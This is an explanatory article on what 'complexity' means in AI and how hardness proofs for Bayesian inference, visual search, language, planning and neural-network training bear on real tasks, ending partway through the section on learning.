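# Evidence that complexity matters in particular AI problems and in single real-world problems

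## Three meanings of complexity and what a demonstration must show

In artificial intelligence (AI), people often explain why machines struggle with a task by calling the task complex. They say this about single capacities such as vision, language and planning, about practical jobs such as driving a car, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The word has no agreed technical sense. Ladyman and Wiesner (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, note that scientists have proposed many measures of it and keep proposing more. Three meanings matter most for AI: the amount of computation a problem needs, the amount someone must specify or know to solve it, and collective behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules a system's parts follow.

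The three meanings give different answers to a simple question: why might a machine find it hard to recognise a chair in a photograph?

One answer comes from computation. Suppose a program divides the photograph into 100 patches and must decide whether each one belongs to the chair or to the background. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to label the patches. If no method is much faster than trying them one by one, a computer would take far too long to finish.

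The difficulty may instead be in defining a chair. A dining chair, a beanbag and a wheelchair have little shape in common, and a tree stump of the right height is not a chair. A rule that sorts all these cases correctly may be enormously long. Writing or learning the rule would be the hard part, while applying it could take a fraction of a second.

The last answer concerns the mechanism of recognition, which may be the interaction of a great many small parts, none of which recognises anything on its own. If nobody can calculate the behaviour of the whole from the rules the parts follow, an engineer who wants to build a chair-recogniser cannot calculate which rules to give the parts.

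A faster search method would remove the computational difficulty, but it would not help an engineer who cannot say what counts as a chair. So evidence that a problem is complex in one of these senses is not evidence that it is complex in the others.

### Computational complexity

Computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the question. In this field, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and an instance is one of those questions. For example, "Is there a tour of these cities no longer than this limit?" is the travelling salesman problem. The same question about twelve named cities and a limit of 3,000 kilometres is an instance.

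Theorists write *n* for the size of an instance (the number of cities, say) and ask how the number of steps grows with *n*. Growth like *n*² and growth like 2<sup>*n*</sup> look similar for small instances and then separate:

| *n* | *n*² | 2<sup>*n*</sup> | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days |
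| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially with the instance size *n*. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle instances about 32 times larger if the algorithm takes *n*² steps, but if it takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the largest manageable *n* increases by only about ten.

Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial (*n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on), and inefficient if the time grows exponentially. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) points out that an exponential method taking 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps would in practice be faster than a polynomial one taking *n*<sup>10000</sup>. He defends the convention because the polynomial methods people actually find have usually been fast enough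 to use.

The standard measure is also the worst case, meaning the resources needed to solve the hardest instance of each size. In *Computational Complexity*, the philosopher Mole (2025) explains that this is because a programmer can make chosen instances of any problem easy by storing their answers in a table, so success on some instances is little evidence of how hard the problem itself is.

A few more terms recur in every hardness proof.

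- *P* is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Example: deciding whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1, which Euclid's ancient method does in a few divisions per digit.
- *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Example: a jigsaw, where one look at the assembled puzzle is enough to see that it is right.
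- *PSPACE* is the class of problems that some method solves with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Example: deciding who can force a win in Hex, a board game in which each move fills a cell for good, so that a program can try every line of play while storing only one line at a time.
- A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem, A, into another, B, that preserves the answers. A fast method for B then yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Example, from Mole: questions about whether a route visits every station of a subway network exactly once translate into questions about colouring a map with three colours.
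- A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. Example: 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of three-part conditions.
- An *upper bound* is a cost that some known method never exceeds. Example: Richard Bellman's method of 1962 for the travelling salesman problem, which cut the cost from about *n*! steps to about 2<sup>*n*</sup>*n*². For 20 cities that is a fall from roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 420 million.
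- A *lower bound* is a proof that no method, known or unknown, can solve the problem with less than a stated amount of time or memory. Example: deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board. This is among the hardest problems in the class EXP (exponential time), and mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P.

People often cite an upper bound as though it were a lower bound. The fastest known way to factor an *n*-digit number takes about 2<sup>*n*<sup>1/3</sup></sup> steps, according to Aaronson, and much of the cryptography on the internet relies on nobody finding a faster one, but nobody has proved that none exists. Likewise, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem. Nearly all theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

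### Description length and complex systems

Conceptual complexity is how much someone must specify or know to solve a problem. Its closest precisely defined counterpart is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a hundred zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a hundred coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record itself. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include running time, and it applies to single objects, whereas computational complexity applies to infinite families of questions.

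The results can be counterintuitive. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that counts as simple because a very short equation defines it. Random noise scores highest. Partly for this reason, the physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed "effective complexity", which measures the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities and leaves out its random features. They think this comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by complexity.

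The term "complex system" is even less precise. Mark Newman writes in the survey *Complex Systems* (2011) that it has no precise technical definition. He thinks most researchers would describe a complex system as many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is more than the sum of their individual behaviours. The narrower property that matters for AI is that nobody can in practice derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules of the parts. The usual example is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules fit in two sentences, but people ordinarily find out what a starting pattern will do by running it. Some researchers hold that intelligence depends on behaviour of this kind.

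A problem can be complex in one of these senses and simple in another. A program that solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every tour fits on a page, but it takes far too long to run on all but small instances. A telephone directory has a long description but is quick to use. The Game of Life has a short description and each step takes very little computation, yet its patterns surprise people.

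Arguments that shift from one sense of complexity to another are common. Yudkowsky criticizes one that starts from the theorem that a closed system with no source of randomness cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, and concludes that a machine cut off from the outside world could not make itself more intelligent. The theorem does not limit ability in this way, because adding random bits to a machine would raise its Kolmogorov complexity without making it any better at mathematics. The conclusion seems to follow only because "complexity" also suggests power and sophistication.

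### The three steps of a demonstration

Whichever meaning they have in mind, people who claim that complexity makes a particular task hard for machines have three things to do:

1. State the real task as a formal problem, with definite instances and a definite standard for a correct answer.
2. Show that the formal problem is complex.
3. Show that the complexity remains in the cases that actually occur, and at the quality of answer that the task needs.

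A warehouse robot, an example from Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, illustrates a failure at step 1. Someone might formalise the robot's task as finding a way through an arbitrary building from camera images alone, and might even prove that problem hard. The proof would be correct, but no warehouse operator has to solve that problem, because they can paint white lines or stick barcode tags on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. The difficulty is more basic with chairs, because nobody has a formal rule that settles which objects are chairs. If a theorist supplies one, any theorem holds for that rule, which may or may not match how people identify chairs.

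The usual mistake at step 2 is to only count the possible answers. A huge number of possible answers is weak evidence that no fast method exists, and so is a long record of failure to find one. Suppose people must share rooms in pairs, but only some pairs get along. There are about 655 million ways to pair off twenty people, and the number grows very quickly with the size of the group, yet Jack Edmonds found a polynomial method for this task in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a later example. Mathematicians had studied tests for prime numbers long before computers existed, but no publication established a polynomial one until 2004.

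Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into complete lines, fails at step 3. Researchers proved in 2004 that certain questions about playing it well are hard to answer in the worst case, even approximately. Their proof translates hard logic problems into sequences of Tetris blocks. As Mole observes, those sequences are hard by design, and the proof gives no information about the random sequences that players actually meet. In other cases, the task excludes the hard instances. There may be no feasible program that can check every set of sentences for consistency, but a set small enough for a person to hold in mind is easy to check.

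The accuracy required of an answer matters as much as the choice of cases. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet Branwen cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the best possible length. The proof of NP-hardness therefore doesn't show that a delivery company that can accept an error of that size will have trouble finding a good enough route.

Step 3 has the least evidence. According to Mole, a result matters for the study of human thinking only if the problem is hard in a significant share of the cases people meet in ordinary life, hard even when a human margin of error is acceptable, and hard even for methods that rely on luck. He reports that such results about naturally arising problems "remain elusive".

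The same steps apply to the other two meanings, with small changes. Someone who argues from conceptual complexity has to show that every solution good enough for the job is long, since a short rule may cover nearly all the chairs in an office. Someone who argues from complex systems has to show that the behaviour cannot be derived from the rules and that an engineer would need to derive it, since trial and error may be enough.

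### One subproblem, one real problem, or AGI

Some claims concern a subproblem, meaning one capacity that AGI is thought to need, and others concern one practical problem, such as planning delivery routes. Both differ from claims about AGI as a whole. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain, and such systems cannot be modelled mathematically in a form that a computer could run. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues more cautiously that there is a significant probability that designing AGI from scratch is computationally intractable. Neither argument, even if it succeeded, would show that a particular problem such as vision, language or driving is complex.

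Reasoning from subproblems up to AGI is no safer. Branwen reconstructs a popular version of this argument, in which most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and powerful AI would therefore change little. He objects that the first premise assumes exact, fully general solutions in the worst case, which real agents seldom need.

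Another reason for caution is that a limit on all feasible computation presumably applies to brains as well. Mole considers it safe to assume that a brain has no exponentially large speed advantage over an ordinary computer, unless quantum effects play a part in thought. A child recognises a chair in well under a second, so on Mole's assumption, recognising chairs as well as a child does, in the cases a child meets, cannot require an infeasible amount of computation. If some formal version of vision is proved NP-hard, that version is probably harder than the task children perform. It could still be very hard to find or learn the method that the child's brain uses, but those are separate problems that need their own proofs.

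### "AI-complete"

The label "AI-complete" seems to join the two levels. It describes a problem that could be solved only by solving the whole of AI. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a problem that is both NP-hard and in NP. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* reproduces the definition from the 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The glossary describes such problems as "just too hard" and gives human-level vision and language understanding as examples.

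The analogy between AI-complete and NP-complete problems does not extend to proof. Calling a problem NP-complete means that every problem in NP has been proven to reduce to it. The Jargon File had no such proof for AI-complete problems. Its support was that all attempts up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require, which is evidence about the methods of 1991. Yampolskiy and others have since tried to define the term formally, but *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, notes that people mostly use it to convey how difficult a problem feels.

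The label "AI-complete" also blurs the meanings of complexity. A 1992 encyclopedia that Yampolskiy quotes classed language understanding as AI-complete because it requires encyclopedic knowledge. That is a claim about conceptual complexity, and it gives no reason to expect long running times. Read plainly, the label is a forecast that nobody will build a machine that understands language as well as a person does but lacks the rest of human intelligence, and one such machine would refute it.

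## Hardness proofs for vision, language, planning and inference

Vision and language understanding, the standard examples of AI-complete problems, have formal versions with hardness proofs, as do planning and reasoning about probabilities. Almost all of these proofs are reductions, often from 3-SAT, that turn each instance of a hard problem into a question about an image, a sentence or a plan.

Whether a hardness proof matters for a machine that has to see or talk depends on the details of how the proof translates one problem into another, so it helps to work through one translation in full.

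### From 3-SAT to a Bayesian network

Inference here means working out how probable something is from what one has observed. For example, a doctor might infer the probability of pneumonia from a patient's cough and fever. A Bayesian network is a diagram for this kind of reasoning. Each node stands for a variable, such as fever or pneumonia. Arrows run to each node from its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

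Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode any satisfiability problem, so a general method for inference would solve all of them.

Take the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3). It has three variables and two conditions, and 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies both. The network for it has six nodes:

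1. Each variable gets a node with no parents that is true with probability 0.5, like a fair coin.
2. Each condition gets a node whose parents are the three variables in it. Its table contains only zeros and ones. The node for the first condition is certainly true unless all three coins come up false, and the node for the second is certainly true unless all three come up true.
3. One last node has the two condition nodes as parents. It is certainly true if both are true and certainly false otherwise.

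Only the coins involve chance, so the network has eight equally likely outcomes:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | First condition | Second condition | Last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | **false** |
| false | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | true | **true** |
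| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | true | true | false | **false** |

Six of the eight succeed, so the last node is true with probability 6/8, or 0.75. For a formula with *n* variables, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. It is zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always tell whether the probability is zero could therefore decide every instance of 3-SAT, even without knowing its exact value. A non-zero probability can be very close to zero. If a formula with 100 variables has only one satisfying assignment, the probability is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>.

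A reduction must also be fast, and this construction is too slow when there are many conditions, because a node's table has a row for every combination of its parents' values. With two conditions the last node's table has four rows, but with 50 it would have more than 10<sup>15</sup>, so writing down the network would take time exponential in the number of conditions. Fleck (2020), in *Bayes Nets 4*, avoids this with a chain of "and" nodes. The first combines two conditions, and each later node combines the previous result with another condition. Fifty conditions then need 49 tables of four rows each.

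The same network supports a stronger result, that exact inference is at least as hard as counting solutions. Multiplying the exact probability by 2<sup>*n*</sup> gives the number of solutions, in this case 0.75 × 8 = 6. Theorists believe counting solutions is much harder than deciding whether one exists. Kwisthout and de Campos set out the proof in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* and add a third version of the question, whether a probability exceeds one half. This is as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula, which is also at least as hard as any problem in NP.

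### Approximate probabilities

Few doctors need to know whether a probability is exactly zero. An estimate would do, and one is easy to get for the network above. Tossing the coins 10,000 times and recording how often the last node comes out true gives a fraction that is nearly always within about 0.01 of 0.75. But this example doesn't show that the hardness comes only from asking for too much precision.

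Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. One of the two kinds of estimate they considered is a relative estimate, which must be within some factor of the true probability. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the true probability is zero. So even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million separates zero from non-zero probabilities, which is enough to decide 3-SAT.

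An absolute estimate has to be within a fixed distance of the truth, say 0.4. Tossing coins produces one quickly when nobody has observed anything, but the problem becomes hard once there is evidence. Suppose someone observes that the last node is true and asks how probable it is that x1 is true. Three of the six successful assignments have x1 true, so the answer is 0.5, but a method with an error of up to 0.4 might return 0.9. That estimate favours true, so x1 is fixed as true. Of the three assignments that remain, one has x2 true, so the probability is 1/3, but the method might return 0.7, and x2 is fixed as true too. Now x3 has probability zero, so the method cannot return more than 0.4, and x3 is fixed as false. The resulting assignment, true, true, false, satisfies the formula. Every estimate was poor, but an error below 0.5 can never lead to a value that rules out all the remaining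 solutions. With *n* variables, *n* such questions produce a solution if there is one, and quickly checking the result shows when there is none.

Randomness also does not help in general. According to Huggins, if a fast randomised method gave either kind of estimate with high probability, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised method too, which theorists do not expect.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to zero. Every table in the reduction except those of the coins consists of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby also found a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. It requires a modest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a node gives to the same value as its parents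 change. Mausam, in *Bayesian Networks Inference*, uses a textbook network about a burglar alarm, in which the chance that the alarm sounds varies from 0.001 to 0.95 depending on whether there has been a burglary or an earthquake. That ratio is 950, which is large but finite, whereas in the logic network the ratio is one to zero. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of determinism, and that variables with real randomness are much safer.

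So the theorem applies to a general-purpose reasoner that must also accept pure logic puzzles presented as networks, not to all reasoning under uncertainty.

### Visual search

Tsotsos's 1989 paper *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* examines how computationally hard it is to find a pattern in an image, and distinguishes two cases. In the task-directed case, the target guides the search, as when someone looks for a red pen on a desk. In the bottom-up case, the search uses only the image data, not knowledge of the target.

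In the bottom-up problem, called Visual Match, each pixel has one score for how well it agrees with the pattern and another for how much it differs from it. The task is to decide whether some set of pixels has a total agreement above one threshold and a total difference below another. The pixels need not touch, because noise or an object in front may hide part of the pattern. An image of *P* pixels therefore has 2<sup>*P*</sup> sets of pixels that could be the match.

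Tsotsos proved Visual Match NP-complete, and *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) gave a simpler proof the same year. Both proofs start from Knapsack, the problem of choosing items with a high enough total value and a low enough total size to fit in a bag. Rensink turns each item into one pixel of an image one pixel high. Suppose the most valuable item is worth 3 and the largest has size 2. Each pixel then carries five measurements, three for value and two for size. An item of value 2 and size 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 in the test image and 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 in the pattern. The agreement is the sum of the products, which is 2, the item's value. The difference is the sum of the gaps, which is 1, the item's size. Matching the pattern is therefore equivalent to packing the bag.

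Tsotsos found that when the target is known, search time grows only linearly with the number of items in the display. He attributed the exponential growth entirely to not knowing in advance which pixels belong to an object, and called the result the strongest possible evidence for abandoning purely bottom-up schemes that try to handle vision in full generality. In his longer 1990 paper, *Analyzing vision at the complexity level*, he also concluded that vision needs an attention mechanism that exploits knowledge of the task.

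In a commentary on that paper, *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, Kube (1991) pointed to weaknesses that the proof inherits from Knapsack. Knapsack is hard only when the numbers in it are enormous. When they are small, it can be solved by dynamic programming, which goes through the items one by one and records in a table the best value reachable at each total size. For an image of 10,000 pixels in which each pixel's difference score is a whole number up to 255, the total difference cannot exceed 2.55 million. The table then has about 25 billion entries, and a computer that fills a billion entries a second finishes in 25 seconds. The same computer could not feasibly try all 2<sup>10,000</sup> sets of pixels.

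The weakness is clear in Rensink's version of the proof, where each pixel needs as many measurements as the largest value plus the largest size. An item worth a trillion therefore requires at least a trillion measurements per pixel. Knapsack is hard only when these numbers are very large, and numbers that large would make the image impossibly large. The reduction is sound if each pixel instead carries scores with a great many digits, but no eye or camera measures light that precisely.

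Tsotsos replied in *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?* (1991). He accepted that the faster methods work, but argued that they depend on components with no counterpart in the brain and that their running times do not match human performance. Twenty-five seconds is indeed far too slow for human vision. But this defence changes the claim, because NP-completeness concerns every possible method. Once Tsotsos excludes methods that brains could not use, a restriction engineers have no reason to accept, his conclusion depends on evidence about brains rather than on the theorem.

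Some methods need less computation than dynamic programming. Most objects occupy a connected region, so the search can be limited to compact regions. Tsotsos calculated in 1987 that this reduces the number of candidates from 2<sup>*P*</sup> to roughly *P*<sup>1.5</sup>, which is a million for 10,000 pixels. Searching a coarse version of the image first reduces the number again. Modern image classifiers label the objects in a photograph in a fixed number of steps, without being told what to look for. They do not solve Visual Match, because they have learned in advance what objects tend to look like, and the bottom-up problem excludes that knowledge.

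### Words and sentences

Edward Barton, Robert Berwick and Eric Ristad brought hardness proofs to linguistics in *Computational Complexity and Natural Language* (1987). Two of their results concern things speakers do without effort: taking words apart and making the parts of a sentence agree.

For words, Barton and his colleagues analysed a model by the Finnish linguist Kimmo Koskenniemi in which a set of rules, all applied at once, relates a word's written form to its dictionary form. In English, such rules recover "spy" plus "s" from "spies". Some languages also have vowel harmony, which requires the vowels in a word to match, so the choice of a vowel at the start constrains every later syllable. Barton and his colleagues proved that analysing words under arbitrary rules of this type is NP-hard. They encoded a satisfiability problem as one long artificial word. Its letters left open whether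 each variable was true or false, a separate harmony rule for each variable forced all its occurrences to take the same value, and one more rule checked that the problem's conditions were met.

Koskenniemi and Kenneth Church answered the proof in *Complexity, Two-Level Morphology and Finnish* (1988). They argued that encoding a formula with 50 variables requires a language with 50 independent harmony processes, while natural languages seldom have more than two. They also timed the system on real Finnish words and found that the work grew about linearly with word length. The proof holds for the model, but the model allows languages that nobody speaks. Barton and his colleagues had also suspected that real words were easier to analyse than their artificial ones, and Barton proposed a faster method that passes constraints between neighbouring letters.

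The result on agreement is harder to dismiss, because it relies only on ambiguity and agreement, which are both common in language. The word "sheep" may be singular or plural, for example, but in "the sheep grazes" the verb shows that it is singular. In the reduction, each variable of a 3-SAT formula becomes a word that could be "true" or "false", and agreement forces every occurrence of the word to have the same value. A grammar rule accepts a three-word phrase only if at least one of its words is "true". The string is therefore grammatical exactly when the formula has a solution.

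The size of the grammar matters here too. The theorem treats the grammar as part of the input, so a larger formula can come with a grammar that has more agreement features. If the grammar is fixed, each category splits into one version for each combination of feature values, and standard parsing methods run in polynomial time. Barton and his colleagues replied that this only hides the difficulty, since ten two-valued features turn one category into 1,024, and thirty turn it into about a billion. Their reply is mathematically correct, but how much it matters for English or Turkish depends on how many features vary independently in those languages, which a linguist can count.

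### Planning, alone and in teams

A planning problem in its simplest form consists of a list of facts that may be true or false, a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions (the facts that must hold before someone can take it) and effects (the facts it changes). In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

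Theorists think this kind of planning is harder than NP-complete problems because a plan may have to be exponentially long, whereas a solution to 3-SAT is a short list that can be checked quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The problem with twenty discs is short to describe, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves.

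Bylander then restricted the actions in various ways to see which restrictions help:

| Actions allowed | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Any | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions and two effects each | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make facts true, but preconditions may require facts to be false | NP-complete |
| Effects only make facts true, and preconditions only require facts to be true | Polynomial time |
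| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

The difficulty of planning depends on whether actions can undo progress, and keeping actions short and simple evidently doesn't help. If actions only make facts true, no plan needs more steps than there are facts. If preconditions also never require a fact to be false, a planner can take every available action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goal has been reached. Even then, finding the shortest plan remains NP-hard.

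Accepting a plan that may not be the best is often the more useful way to get around a hardness result. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that finding the shortest way to rearrange stacks of toy blocks is NP-hard. But it is easy to find a plan at most twice as long as the shortest, which could be good enough for a household robot. The plan is to put every block that has to move onto the table, then build the required stacks. This moves each of those blocks at most twice, and even the shortest plan has to move each one at least once.

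*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, 2002) examines planning for several agents that share a goal. Each agent sees only part of the situation and has to choose its actions from its own observations. The problem is to decide whether some set of strategies achieves a given expected score within a limited number of steps. The paper proves that with two or more agents this problem is complete for NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, that no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method.

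The reduction behind it starts with a huge floor, for example one whose side length is a 20-digit number, and a rule about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment gives each of two agents one square, and each must name the tile that lies there. The agents cannot communicate, and neither knows which square the other was given. If they get the same square, they must name the same tile, and if they get neighbouring squares, their tiles must be compatible. They can be certain of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the entire floor, so finding a perfect joint strategy means finding such a tiling.

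If the agents can communicate freely and instantly, this kind of hardness disappears, because they can pool their observations and act as a single agent. Problems in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world are also easier, typically NP-complete. Approximation helps less here than it did with the blocks. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that, in the general case, finding a strategy guaranteed to come close to the best possible score is as hard as finding the best strategy.

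### The tractable cognition thesis

A child recognises a chair quickly, so if a formal version of the task is intractable, it is probably harder than what the child does. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned this reasoning into a principle for judging models of the mind. At the most abstract level, a model specifies which function from inputs to outputs a person computes. Under van Rooij's principle, if that function is intractable, the model is wrong or leaves out a restriction on the inputs that people actually handle.

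Four statements cannot all be true together:

- The formal problem F describes task T.
- People perform T quickly.
- Brains cannot solve intractable problems quickly.
- F is intractable.

A hardness proof shows that a formal problem F cannot be solved quickly, assuming P and NP differ. Anyone who uses the proof as evidence that a task T is hard must assume that F describes T correctly, and so must deny that people do T quickly, which is absurd for ordinary vision or speech. Van Rooij instead rejects the assumption that F describes T. On this view, a theorem that seemed to show why machines struggle with vision is evidence that F was a poor description of vision. Tsotsos drew this conclusion from his own proof, arguing that since people have no such trouble, the brain must be solving a different version of the problem.

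One objection is that people only approximate the right answer. Van Rooij replies that approximating an intractable function is often intractable as well, and Dagum and Luby's work is a clear example. Where a quick approximation does exist, a good model should describe it, since it is what people compute. A similar reply applies to the suggestion that people use rules of thumb. A rule of thumb that works in most everyday cases quickly computes a different function from the one in the original model, and whoever proposes it still has to say which cases it works for.

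The thesis is less useful to people who build machines than it may seem. It implies that a tractable version of a task exists but doesn't identify that version, and finding it can take decades. It also applies only to tasks people do well. Nobody is good at 3-SAT in general. *Explaining Necessary Truths* (Kardeş and DeDeo, 2025) gives a formula with only four variables and six conditions whose single solution is already not obvious. The thesis also doesn't weaken a hardness proof for finding the best strategy for a team of drones, because no human team finds perfect strategies either. Hardness proofs are therefore most credible as evidence about tasks that people also do poorly, and least credible about sight and speech, the tasks that first led people to call AI hard.

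### Finding the source of the hardness

Parameterised complexity is a branch of complexity theory that tries to identify the missing restriction, if there is one. Theorists choose a feature of the instance other than its size, called the parameter *k*, and ask whether the exponential growth in running time can be confined to *k*. Kwisthout and de Campos define a problem as fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time *f*(*k*) × *n*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *n* is the instance size, *c* is a constant and *f* may grow arbitrarily fast. Such an algorithm is fast on large instances as long as *k* is small.

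The number of steps depends heavily on where *k* appears in the formula. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, a method that takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *n* steps needs about a million, while one that takes *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup>. Both count as polynomial in *n* for any fixed *k*.

Inference in Bayesian networks is the best-understood example. The parameter is treewidth, roughly a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Computing it means linking all the parents of each node to one another, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and covering the network with overlapping groups of nodes that can be arranged as a tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement whose largest group is smallest. In the six-node network for the formula above, the three coins and the two condition nodes are all linked to one another and must share a group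 of five, so the treewidth is 4.

A standard method handles one group of variables at a time. If every variable is either true or false, a group of five needs a table of 32 rows, and a network of 1,000 variables with treewidth 4 needs at most about 32,000 rows in total. At a treewidth of 60, a single group would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> rows. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces this to an algorithm that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988, whose running time is exponential only in the treewidth when the number of values per variable is limited. Engineers had turned the result into a rule of thumb that each variable should have few parents.

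In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that no method that accepts arbitrary networks can be efficient without small treewidth, unless 3-SAT is easier than almost anyone thinks. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and says that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps for some *c* greater than 1. The proof again translates the problem into whether a probability exceeds zero, using relation nodes and "and" nodes. This time the translation can increase the treewidth only slightly, so they could not gather the conditions in one last node or pair them off in a tree, and had to thread the "and" nodes through the groups that define the treewidth.

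Kwisthout and colleagues allow that special classes of networks may be easy for some other reason. One such reason is the absence of extreme probabilities, if an estimate is enough. An engineer with a real diagnostic network can therefore measure two separate sources of hardness in it, tangled connections and near-certain rules.

Van Rooij prefers this definition of tractability for the same reason. Requiring polynomial time on all inputs would exclude models whose running time is exponential only in a quantity that stays small in daily life. The Finnish case is one example, with the number of harmony processes as the parameter. Visual Match is another, since the running time of dynamic programming depends on the size of the scores.

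The approach can also rule out plausible explanations, such as the idea that people find everyday plans easily because those plans are short. In 2012, Christer Bäckström and colleagues found that planning remains hard when the length of the plan is the parameter. Under standard assumptions, the exponent on the size of the problem has to grow with the length of the plan. A traveller who plans a ten-step journey among thousands of possible actions must be relying on some other regularity, such as most of those actions being irrelevant to the journey.

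## Hardness proofs for learning, and the dispute over human-like AI

The proofs so far concern how hard it is to perform a task. But engineers now seldom hand-write programs to recognize images, translate or converse. Instead, they train neural networks, which are webs of simple units called nodes, by adjusting the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the network reproduces a set of examples. Showing that this learning is hard requires separate proofs.

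### Training a network with three nodes

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992) that even a tiny network can be hard to train. Two of its nodes each multiply every input by a weight, add up the results and output yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The third node outputs yes only if both of the others do. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output on every training example.

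The proof starts from a puzzle about splitting a set. Suppose a teacher wants to divide Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee into two teams so that no group of friends is all on one team. The groups are Ann and Ben, and Ben, Cal and Dee. With many children and many groups, this puzzle is NP-complete. The translation gives the network one input per child and these training examples:

| Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Required answer |
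|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If a network fits the table, at least one of its two reading nodes rejects each child alone. The children the first node rejects alone form team one, and the rest form team two. The first node accepts the row of zeros, so its threshold is below zero, and every child on team one has a negative weight at or below that threshold. Adding such weights only lowers the total. If a whole group were on team one, the first node would therefore reject the group, but the table requires it to accept. The same reasoning applies to team two and the second node, so the teams split every group.

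Any good split also produces a network. With Ann and Cal on team one, the first node can use a weight of −1 for each of them, 4 for each of the others and a threshold of −0.5. The second node does the same for Ben and Dee. A method that always found weights that fit, whenever such weights exist, would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

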